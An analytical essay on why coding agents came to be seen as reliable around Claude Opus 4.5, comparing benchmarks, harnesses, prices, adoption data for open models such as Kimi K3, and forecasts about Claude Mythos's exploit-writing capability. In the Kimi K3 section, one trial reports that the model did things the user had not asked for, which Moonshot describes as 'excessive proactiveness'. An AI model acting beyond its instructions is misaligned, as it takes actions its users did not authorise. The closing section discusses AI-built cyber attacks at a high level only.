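OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days later. Within weeks, experienced programmers reported that coding agents had become reliable enough for daily work. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), both models score level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. Either the index did not capture an important change in the models, or something other than the models changed how people worked.

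### What programmers reported

Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out, but the programmer Simon Willison was not yet using it every day. He recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) that he had to correct it too often for it to save him much time. Opus 4.5 generally solved most of his problems on the first try, and OpenAI's November models improved Codex similarly. He experimented over the December holidays, and by January he was ready to use the agents for his actual work.

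In a short post on 4 January, Willison (2026) had already called the change an inflection point, but he named the models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The software engineer Martin Fowler names the same pair in *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026). GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, not in November. The slip matters because GPT-5.2 scores four points higher than GPT-5.1 on the ECI. If GPT-5.2 was the OpenAI model that changed people's habits, the index did rise at about the right time.

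Fowler gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. He quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades and only later realised he had. Fowler also quotes Willison's January post, so his account and Willison's are not independent. Both men follow AI closely, and their reports can't show how many other programmers changed their habits.

### The composite indices

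The scores below all come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

| Model | Open or closed | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 29 September 2025 | 147.2 | 144.4–153.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 | 147.0–156.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3–157.3 |
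| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

For someone using Claude Code, the relevant change was from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, a rise of 2.7 points in eight weeks. The recent rate of 14 points a year would give about two points in that time, so Opus 4.5 did not stand out on the index. Anyone using the index to look for a breakthrough that month would have picked Gemini 3 Pro. The order was the same on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index then in use, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both scored 70, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

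The intervals are wide enough that Opus 4.5 could have been several points better or worse than either GPT-5 or Kimi K2.6. But every interval in the table extends from about 3 points below the score to about 7 above it, which suggests that much of the error affects all the models alike. If so, the differences between them are more certain than the intervals imply. The ECI scores could therefore be missing a lead of a few points, but they provide no evidence of one.

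Taken at face value, the table shows two open models reaching the level of Opus 4.5 in April 2026, less than five months after its release. But in late May, when Kimi K2.6 had been available for a month, Nathan Lambert did not think open models had caught up. He predicted in an essay that they might take longer than expected to match Opus 4.5 as agents, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur.

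### Coding and agent benchmarks

An average over many subjects could easily hide an improvement in programming. Anthropic published these scores with Opus 4.5:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 77.2% | 80.9% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 50.0% | 59.3% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| MCP Atlas (using tools) | 43.8% | 62.3% | Not given | Not given |
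| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 13.6% | 37.6% | 17.6% | 31.1% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding test, Opus 4.5 solved about 18 more of the 500 problems than Sonnet 4.5 did. Its gains on MCP Atlas and ARC-AGI-2 were much larger, so at least some benchmarks did register an improvement.

It is hard to tell which benchmark jumps mark a threshold. In the same document, Sonnet 4.5 scores 98.0% on a simulated telecoms help desk, up from 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, which was released less than two months earlier. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the score rose from 44.4% to 61.4% between the two models. Anyone who declared a threshold whenever an agent benchmark rose by 15 points would also have declared one in September, when Sonnet 4.5 was released, but Willison does not count that model among his inflection points.

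Scores on SWE-bench Verified also suggest that open models caught up very quickly. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax reported a score of 80.2% for its open model M2.5, which means it solved three or four fewer problems than Opus 4.5. MiniMax also rated the two models about equal on its own private test of building software.

MiniMax got its 80.2% by running M2.5 inside Claude Code. The same model scored 79.7% in another harness, Droid, and 76.1% in a third, OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% in Droid and 75.9% in OpenCode, so both models did at least three points worse in OpenCode. Changing the harness can therefore move a score about as much as going from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. A benchmark with that much noise can't show whether Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold or whether M2.5 did so less than three months later.

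### Lambert's robustness argument

Lambert thinks closed models have qualities that benchmarks don't capture. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that they have tended to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he writes, for example, that open models handle long contexts less well and that users have to reset agents running them more often than Claude Code or Codex. He adds that open models are still far closer to closed ones than many people expected.

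His explanation starts with training. Developers now train models on large numbers of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. If a company can build or buy environments that resemble a benchmark, its model will do well on that benchmark. A programmer's own problems differ from the benchmark's in many small ways, and a model that learned a narrower range of tasks will see a larger drop in performance on them. Two models that both solve 80% of SWE-bench Verified could solve, say, 70% and 50% of one person's actual requests.

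Lambert therefore expects closed models to dominate as personal assistants and open models to spread in repetitive automation, a prediction that can be tested. A company that automates one repetitive job can try an open model on it beforehand and keep using it if it works, but someone who brings a new problem every hour can't.

His best example of misleading scores is Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark results but, in his words, "remarkable irrelevance" to agents. The example supports his claim that scores can fail to predict usefulness. But because Gemini 3 is a closed model, it also weakens the claim that closed models in general have the missing quality. It fits better with his point elsewhere that companies with popular coding agents can learn from how people use them.

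Lambert's argument is consistent with the longer lag that Ihle found on private tests. But "robustness" is partly a label for whatever the scores don't explain about people's preferences, so testers would have to measure it separately before it could count as the cause.

### Harnesses, holidays, hindsight and habit

In *Claude Code Hits Different*, Lambert himself offers a different explanation for the improvement in the winter of 2025. It seemed to arrive at least some weeks after Opus 4.5 did, and he suspected a small change to the product. Anthropic did change Claude Code the day it released Opus 4.5. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a better planning mode, in which the agent asks questions and writes a plan that the user can edit before work starts.

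METR's tests count against the idea that the harness made the agent more capable. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a very simple loop of acting and looking at the result. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, or about even. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own harness only 14.5% of the time. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code hardly changed the result.

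However, METR ran these agents without a person, and a planning mode that asks questions is useful only if someone answers them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, even though no user was present. The harness may still have made the agent much easier to supervise, which would matter a lot to someone like Willison.

Opus 4.5 also cost a third as much as its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the special caps on Opus and raised many subscribers' limits so that they could use it for daily work. One early customer wrote that previous Opus models had been too expensive to use routinely. The lower price let more people discover the new model, but price alone can't explain the change. Opus 4.1 did worse than the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 on most of Anthropic's agent tests, so programmers would have gained little from cheaper access to the older Opus.

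Many of them discovered it during the Christmas break, when, as Fowler points out, people too busy to experiment at work had two free weeks. This could explain why so many reports appeared around the new year, and perhaps why Lambert noticed the improvement late. It explains less about why Lambert and Willison changed their minds, because Lambert had already used coding agents extensively for six to nine months and Willison knew Claude Code well enough to have rejected it as a daily tool.

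Hindsight is a harder objection to dismiss. Anthropic's launch post reported testers saying that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach, but launch posts usually contain such praise, and people remember the praise that later proved right. Willison calls Opus 4.5 consequential "with hindsight". On 24 November 2026, two weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, he was getting a great deal done with it but couldn't decide whether it was another inflection point or an incremental improvement. An observer in early December 2025 would have been just as unsure about Opus 4.5. Willison had made up his mind about that model by 4 January 2026, though, so he had only six weeks of hindsight.

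Habit and brand could partly explain the later preference for Claude over open models with equal scores. Programmers who learned Claude Code in December had reasons to stay with it, and they may blame an unfamiliar model for mistakes they would forgive in a familiar one. A company could test this by running several models behind one harness, hiding which is which, and counting how often its programmers have to correct each one. Lambert's case would be much stronger if the preference for Opus 4.5 persisted, but habit would be the better explanation if it disappeared.

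Most likely, the models improved at this kind of work, and the lower price, the new planning mode and the holidays led many people to notice at once. The change in the models may have been modest. One customer in Anthropic's post reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool calls and in building the software. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but a reduction of that size would let an agent complete two to four times as many steps before its first mistake.

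### Measures that could show a threshold

**Success on every attempt.** Most benchmarks report how often a model solves a task on one attempt. That figure can't distinguish between these two invented agents:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

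If an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time, a user can learn what it is able to do and check that work less closely. If its successes vary from one attempt to the next, every result needs checking. Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 could differ in this way and still both score about 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Measuring the difference would need no new tests, since Anthropic averaged its score over five trials and MiniMax over four.

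Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 closed models, including Opus 4.5, on two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks and the other with 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked each agent how confident it was. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy did, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

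Their consistency measure is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36 on that task, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Consistency alone is therefore a poor sign of usefulness, and the share of tasks an agent completes on every attempt is the better figure to watch for a threshold.

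The three companies' models, including Google's, had similar overall reliability, so these results don't support the robustness argument that Gemini lost out because it was less reliable. But Rabanser and colleagues didn't test open models, programming tasks or Gemini 3 Pro itself. They also point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews the work before it takes effect. Programmers may have started to rely on agents once mistakes became rare enough and easy enough to fix, long before the agents became consistent.

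**80% time horizons.** An agent's 80% horizon should be closer than its 50% horizon to what programmers mean by "reliable". METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released the same month. METR had described Codex-Max as an on-trend improvement, so the more relevant measure showed no jump at the time. METR later revised its task set and put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 49 minutes.

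The 50% horizon is no clearer. According to METR, Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the original tasks and 1.5 times on the revised ones. The trends METR fitted to each set imply growth by factors of about 1.6 and 1.8 over the three and a half months between the two releases, so Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend on the original tasks and behind it on the revised ones. The intervals on the revised tasks, 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 117 to 480 for GPT-5, overlap heavily.

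A harness could count how many times a person has to correct the agent on each task, since Willison's complaint about earlier agents was that he had to correct them too often. In the earlier example, a person spends 10 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work on a task that would otherwise take an hour. If each correction takes another 10 minutes, an agent that needs five corrections saves no time, while one that needs a single correction saves 40 minutes. A benchmark that leaves the agent alone marks both as failures, so a large fall in corrections could change how people work while the benchmark score barely moved.

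A team can measure how much of an agent's work it accepts by recording the share of changes it keeps after review and the share still in the software a month later. This measure reflects faults that automatic tests miss. Reviewers may become less careful as they get used to the agent, so it helps to have somebody recheck a random sample.

### OpenAI's figures from real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements of this kind. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and estimates how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, gives these rates for work that agents completed on their own:

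| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March 2026, four months after programmers began calling agents reliable, OpenAI's agents were still failing three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Both can be true if programmers mostly give agents shorter tasks and correct the agents as they work. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, supports this explanation, as more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

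Success rates varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, and notes that seemingly finished work can still need substantial correction.

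That variation makes the overall rise hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose an agent succeeds 79% of the time at monitoring and 25% of the time at writing serving code, and never improves at either. If its users at first ask only for serving code and later make monitoring 40% of their requests, its overall success rate rises from 25% to 47%, about the same as the increase OpenAI reported. Monitoring did grow notably between January and August. OpenAI could remove most of this effect by publishing the trend for each type of work separately.

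In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the figures to criticize time horizons based on benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his.

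Part of the difference comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of three to four times. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from general capability scores, and the conversion could introduce a large error. His comparison is strong evidence that a nine-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can reliably do nine hours of somebody's real work, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the shortfall.

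If Naam is roughly right, agents became part of programmers' daily work while their 80% horizon on real tasks was still only minutes. Someone waiting for a benchmark to show that agents could reliably complete day-long tasks would have missed the threshold.

OpenAI's published success rates begin in January 2026, too late to show whether anything changed in November. OpenAI could run the same classifier on its Codex sessions from October 2025 to January 2026 to see whether unaided success rose or interventions fell, and whether that happened with GPT-5.1 in November or only with GPT-5.2 in December. The sample might be small, because the median OpenAI researcher still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026.

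## Judging whether open models have crossed the coding-agent threshold

People's behaviour might show whether a model has crossed a threshold when benchmarks can't settle it. On 26 May 2026 Nathan Lambert proposed such a test in his newsletter, Interconnects (2026). He wrote that open models will have had their own Opus 4.5 moment when they become very useful inside an agent harness, and that use will explode if they do so at prices as low as $5 a month. Five to six months after programmers took up Opus 4.5, he saw no such open model, and he guessed that the wait could be closer to 12 months or more. He dates the Opus moment to December 2025, so the open-model equivalent would come in December 2026 at the earliest.

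### A checklist for the test

Usefulness and an explosion in use can come apart. An open model may be very useful to programmers while its developer has too few chips to serve them. Use may also explode because companies want cheap chatbots, without a single programmer changing tools. Four checks help to separate these cases:

| Check | What would count as a pass | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
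| Same harness, different model | Programmers swap an open model into Claude Code or Codex and correct it no more often than they corrected Opus 4.5 | Comparing it with the latest closed model, which is a harder test |
| Sustained daily use | Programmers still give open models their main work after a month or more | Reviews from launch week |
| Share of agent traffic | Open models process a large share of the tokens in coding agents | Their share of all tokens, which includes chatbots |
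| Willingness to pay | Customers who can easily use either kind pay for open models for demanding work | Share of revenue, which is low for any cheap product |

Opus 4.5 is a fixed point of comparison, but reviewers rarely use it. By July 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, so reviewers compared Kimi K3 with those. An open model can perform worse than both and still be better than Opus 4.5.

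### Kimi K3 in programmers' hands

Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) came closest to the same-harness check. He kept his usual Claude Code setup but sent its requests to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. K3 felt slow at first, but within an hour he had forgotten which model he was using. He still preferred Opus for difficult decisions because it handled ambiguity better, stopped when it should and was less likely to do things he hadn't asked for. Moonshot AI lists excessive proactiveness and sensitivity to the harness among K3's limitations, so some of these problems may come from running K3 in software built around Claude.

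His session cost $7.18. At list prices, the same tokens would have cost about $11.96 with Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Fable 5, though he did not run the work on either, and they might have used more or fewer tokens. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, the $4.78 saved over Opus pays for less than five minutes, which a single extra correction could use up. The saving over Fable pays for almost 17 minutes. K3 could therefore be good enough for most of a programmer's work and still not be worth switching to from Opus.

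Florian Brand, who writes about open models with Lambert, used K3 at his job. In *Open models recap*, their July podcast, he describes its code as simpler and more readable than Codex's. But when he had Codex check that code, it found unusual cases that K3 had missed. He placed K3 at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this work. Both came after GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that Fowler and Willison name alongside Opus 4.5, so Brand's ranking puts K3 past the threshold of late 2025. His main complaint was the wait, because customers had overloaded Moonshot AI's servers. He said that working with K3 every day would slow him down, but that it would still be usable. Brand works for Prime Intellect, which has a business interest in open models, but he also reports K3's faults.

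Other early trials mostly agree. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, published two days after the launch, Bochinski (2026) ran K3 alongside Claude on his normal coding work and couldn't tell them apart by output quality or token count. In *Kimi K3 Is Already Close to Claude on a Real Coding Task*, Schmalbach (2026) gave K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same repository-wide coding task, and all three passed the same external check. Because they all passed, the task can't rank them, but it does show that K3 can finish work of that size.

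K3 did especially well at building web pages. According to R&D World's *China's Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*, it entered Arena's web development leaderboard in first place, 48 points ahead of Fable 5, which corresponds to winning about 57% of votes between the two. However, the developer Theo Browne, who spent a day building with K3, judged its interfaces slightly worse than Claude's and better than OpenAI's.

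Programmers can also run K3 in Kimi Code, Moonshot AI's own harness, but that has different problems. Journal du Net's *Kimi Code peut-il vraiment remplacer Claude Code ?* rates K3 as excellent for everyday work but Fable 5 as clearly better for very complex tasks. It also finds Kimi Code more rudimentary than Claude Code. For example, Kimi Code can't run jobs in the cloud, so the user has to leave a computer on.

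Bochinski, Dubach, Schmalbach and Brand all formed their opinions within about a week of K3's launch, too early to show whether people kept using it. Five weeks after the launch, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis judged K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. They contrasted the two models with DeepSeek-R1, which they said nobody used for economically valuable work. They preferred Fable 5, and attributed this partly to the products Anthropic has built around it. Their preference is evidence against K3 as a replacement for Fable, but it hardly bears on whether K3 had caught up with Opus 4.5.

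### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The case for GLM-5.3 is weaker. Cloutier and colleagues gave their opinion only a week after Z.ai announced the model, and a general opinion can't show how often programmers have to correct it. Brand used its predecessor, GLM-5.2, for cleaning up code and other routine jobs, because his company had a very fast copy, and he put it at about the level of Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model. He thought a programmer could get far with K3 as the main agent and GLM-5.2 doing smaller jobs under it. If GLM-5.3 is only a better assistant of this kind, it hasn't matched Opus 4.5, which Willison could give most of his daily coding problems.

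Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3 but was received less well. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and that Moonshot AI had been accused of paying people to promote it. On 25 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects* that the allegations came from one person's screenshot of press instructions, and that he knew of no corroboration. Although unproven, the allegations are a reason to give less weight to the praise from launch week.

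Paid promotion wouldn't explain the criticism, though. When Lambert asked people online for their impressions, many said the model didn't seem great and others said it was fine. K3's reception had been nearly unanimous. Replies to a post are a poor sample, and at that point people could use the model only through Moonshot AI's own service.

Brand suspects the mismatch arose because Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro more for reaching known goals than for exploring. The tests then in the Intelligence Index were fairly short and gave the agent a clear goal. ProgramBench, on which the model did less well, is long and requires the agent to explore before it knows what the solution looks like. Lambert added that a model this large has to handle vague requests well to justify its slowness, because DeepSeek's much smaller V4.1-Flash is not far behind on well-defined coding tasks. If they are right, K3.1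 Pro improved at work that programmers could already give to a faster and cheaper model.

### Tokens, requests and money

The software company Vercel runs the AI Gateway, which routes requests from developers' applications to many companies' models. The figures below come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* for August, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* for September.

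| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% (later revised to 13%) | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

Use on OpenRouter also shifted toward open models. In 2025 closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue there, according to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Tunguz (2026) calculated in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that by the summer of 2026 open models were processing 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models.

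Much of this growth has little to do with coding agents, although it looks like the explosion Lambert predicted. Open models' share on Vercel's gateway had nearly tripled by June, before K3 came out, and DeepSeek alone accounted for 22.6 of the 29 percentage points that month. DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash was the most heavily used model on the gateway in July, according to Vercel, and DeepSeek took share from Google mainly in consumer products such as personal assistants.

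By contrast, Anthropic received at least 72% of the money spent on coding agents in June. Google processed 24% of all tokens on the gateway but less than 2% of those in coding agents, so a developer's overall share is a poor predictor of its share of coding. Google's models are closed, so open developers aren't the only ones that fail this check. In May, Lambert argued in Interconnects that if even Google had no real competitor to Claude Code, open developers probably wouldn't have one soon either.

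Prices explain most of the difference between the two columns in the table. If open models process a share s of all tokens, and one of their tokens costs r times as much as a closed model's, then

open models' share of spending = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports, based on data from OpenRouter and Microsoft, that open models are 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence, so r is 0.1. At that price, open models that processed half of all tokens would receive 9% of the spending, and they would need to process 91% of tokens to receive half of it. A customer who moved every task from closed to open models would spend 90% less. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that open models are not useful.

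Solving the formula for r shows that an open token on Vercel's gateway cost about a tenth as much as a closed one in June and about an eighth as much in September. Open models' share of spending rose nearly sixfold mostly because customers used many more open-model tokens. The rise is not a sign that customers had become willing to pay closed-model prices for open models.

Counting requests gives a third picture, because requests vary enormously in size. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports that almost a third of the requests in Vercel's November report went to models that sort, score or choose between options instead of writing text. Such requests can be very short, while the average request in Dubach's coding session with K3 contained about 119,000 tokens of instructions and earlier work. An afternoon of coding can therefore use more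 tokens than thousands of these short requests, yet add very little to the request count.

Even within a coding session, token counts are a poor guide to cost. K3 reread most of Dubach's tokens from a cache at a tenth of the normal input price. The text it wrote made up 0.6% of the tokens but 17% of the bill. An agent that keeps rereading a long history will add many tokens to an open model's share without necessarily doing more work.

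Neither gateway covers programmers who subscribe to Claude Code or Codex directly, so both probably understate the use of closed models for coding. They also leave out companies that run open models on their own servers. And their customers are unusually ready to change models, since gateways are made for switching between them.

### Who keeps paying for closed models

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 61% in June and 64% in August. By the November report it had fallen to about 32%, according to Clubic. Clubic doesn't report where the money went, so this rapid fall might not mean that open models had begun to take over the valuable work. OpenAI's share was only about 15%, and spending on images and video was growing. According to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), the four paid models used by the most teams were still all Anthropic's.

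TechCentral.ie reports that nine out of ten teams that had been using Anthropic's Fable 5 cut back in August, and that more of them moved to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model. An open model has to beat the supplier's cheaper closed model as well as its expensive one, and a team that switches to Opus 5 doesn't need to learn how a new model behaves.

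Spending records from ordinary companies show the same concentration on programming. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp, which processes business expenses, could assign to a department. But Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. That revenue mostly reflects the choices of a few technology and finance companies, so thousands of smaller firms could move to open models without changing it much.

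Counting customers helps with that problem. In June, roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open model in production. In the two weeks after GLM-5.2's release, the number of customers using it grew far faster than its token use, which suggests that many teams were trying it on small jobs and had not yet adopted it for sustained use.

Sustained use of one model may be too strict a test, because most closed models fail it too. TechRadar reports that use of a typical model on the gateway peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. A fairer test would be whether a team that moves on from one open model chooses another open one or goes back to Claude.

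The $5 price in Lambert's test has not been properly tried either. Kimi's cheapest paid plan costs $19 a month, against $20 for Claude Pro. Kimi's larger plans are a better deal, with five times its standard allowance costing $39, while Anthropic charges $100 for five times its own. That can save heavy users a lot, but it is unlikely to attract people who would pay $5 but not $20. The overloaded servers also limited use. A small share of coding traffic in the summer of 2026 could therefore reflect prices and a shortage of chips as much as any weakness in K3.

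### The "Fable class"

While open models were approaching Opus 4.5, closed developers released more capable models. Willison calls models "Fable class" if they can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and tools. In June, he asked Fable 5 to fix a display fault in Safari, and it built its own screenshot tool and logging server to track the fault down. In November, he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a beep to within about 40 centimetres.

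His list on 24 November names Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a possible addition. All are closed. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released 20 days before the list, had already matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index at its release.

Willison's omission of K3.1 Pro proves little, because he may not have used the model much. He was classifying models by his own experience, and he doesn't write that he tried K3.1 Pro and found it inadequate. His list also leaves out Meta's closed model Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert placed just above K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index in October.

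Direct comparisons are better evidence, and they tend to favor closed models. Dubach would not call K3 a Fable 5-class model, and Journal du Net also preferred Fable 5 for the hardest work. Both judged K3, and K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap. But in October, after K3.1 Pro was out, Lambert still found Fable especially good for vague requests and described the best closed models as a major step ahead in flexibility and reliability. He thought open models were far more competitive in coding than in other office work.

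Willison's examples would make a good trial. A tester could give K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 the Safari fault and the five microphones, with the same tools and a generous token budget, and repeat each task ten times. If K3.1 Pro solved them about as often as Fable 5.1, its absence from the list would no longer matter. But it would not be Fable class, whatever its score, if it needed a person to suggest each next step.

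### Lambert's forecast on 5 December 2026

| Open model | As useful as Opus 4.5 in a coding harness? | Still in daily use after a month? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Probably | Plausible, but the trials were too short to show it |
| GLM-5.3 | Perhaps for routine work, unproven as a main agent | Unproven |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably, since it builds on K3, though early users disagreed about its quality | Too early, with weights available for only a month |

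Lambert was probably too pessimistic about the usefulness of open models. Moonshot AI published K3's weights just over eight months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Brand's comparison of K3 with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is the strongest evidence that K3 had caught up with Opus 4.5 by then. Dubach forgot for an hour which model he was using, which also suggests that it had. A blind trial of K3 against Opus 4.5 would make the conclusion firmer.

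His caution about use has held up better. Token use grew sharply, but the gateway data doesn't show programmers moving their main work to open models the way they took up Claude Code in the winter of 2025. Twelve months have only just passed, and "12+" allows for more, so this part of the forecast has not failed.

Lambert set no figure for an explosion, so people can disagree about when one has happened. A workable test would be whether open models process at least a quarter of the tokens in coding agents for three months in a row. Vercel already sorts its traffic by type of use and could publish that share every month.

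## Judging a crossing in cyber capability: Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3

Several people wrote down their forecasts before any open model came near the hacking threshold that worried people in 2026. An open model came near it within five months, so those forecasts can be checked.

### The capability Anthropic withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that defend software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's later report on an open rival, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to follow and wanted to give defenders a head start.

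An attacker needs to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets somebody misuse a program, and write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clear evidence of a leap only in exploit writing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a Cyber ECI built much like its general index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

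The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Counts of discovered vulnerabilities are therefore a poor way to tell whether anyone has crossed the Mythos threshold.

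### Predictions about an open Mythos

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), an essay of 30 October, collected three predictions from the week of the announcement. Chmura (2026) made another later the same month in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, and Epoch AI made one in June.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Such capabilities would soon spread, and the fallout "could be severe" |
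| 9 April | Zvi Mowshowitz, newsletter writer | Attackers with Mythos would have new exploits for nearly all software, and "chaos" would follow |
| 10 April | Rob Wiblin, podcast host | "An actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model |
| 28 April | Chmura | Attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the coming months, with a higher risk of large-scale disruption |
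| 11 June | Epoch AI | If Mythos-level abilities became widely available, successful attacks would probably increase greatly unless fixes came much faster |

None of these includes a number, and only Chmura's has even a rough date. Their conditions also differ. Chmura expected more attacks whether or not an open model appeared. Wiblin was describing criminals having Mythos in the spring, before defenders had used it, so a calm autumn would not prove him wrong.

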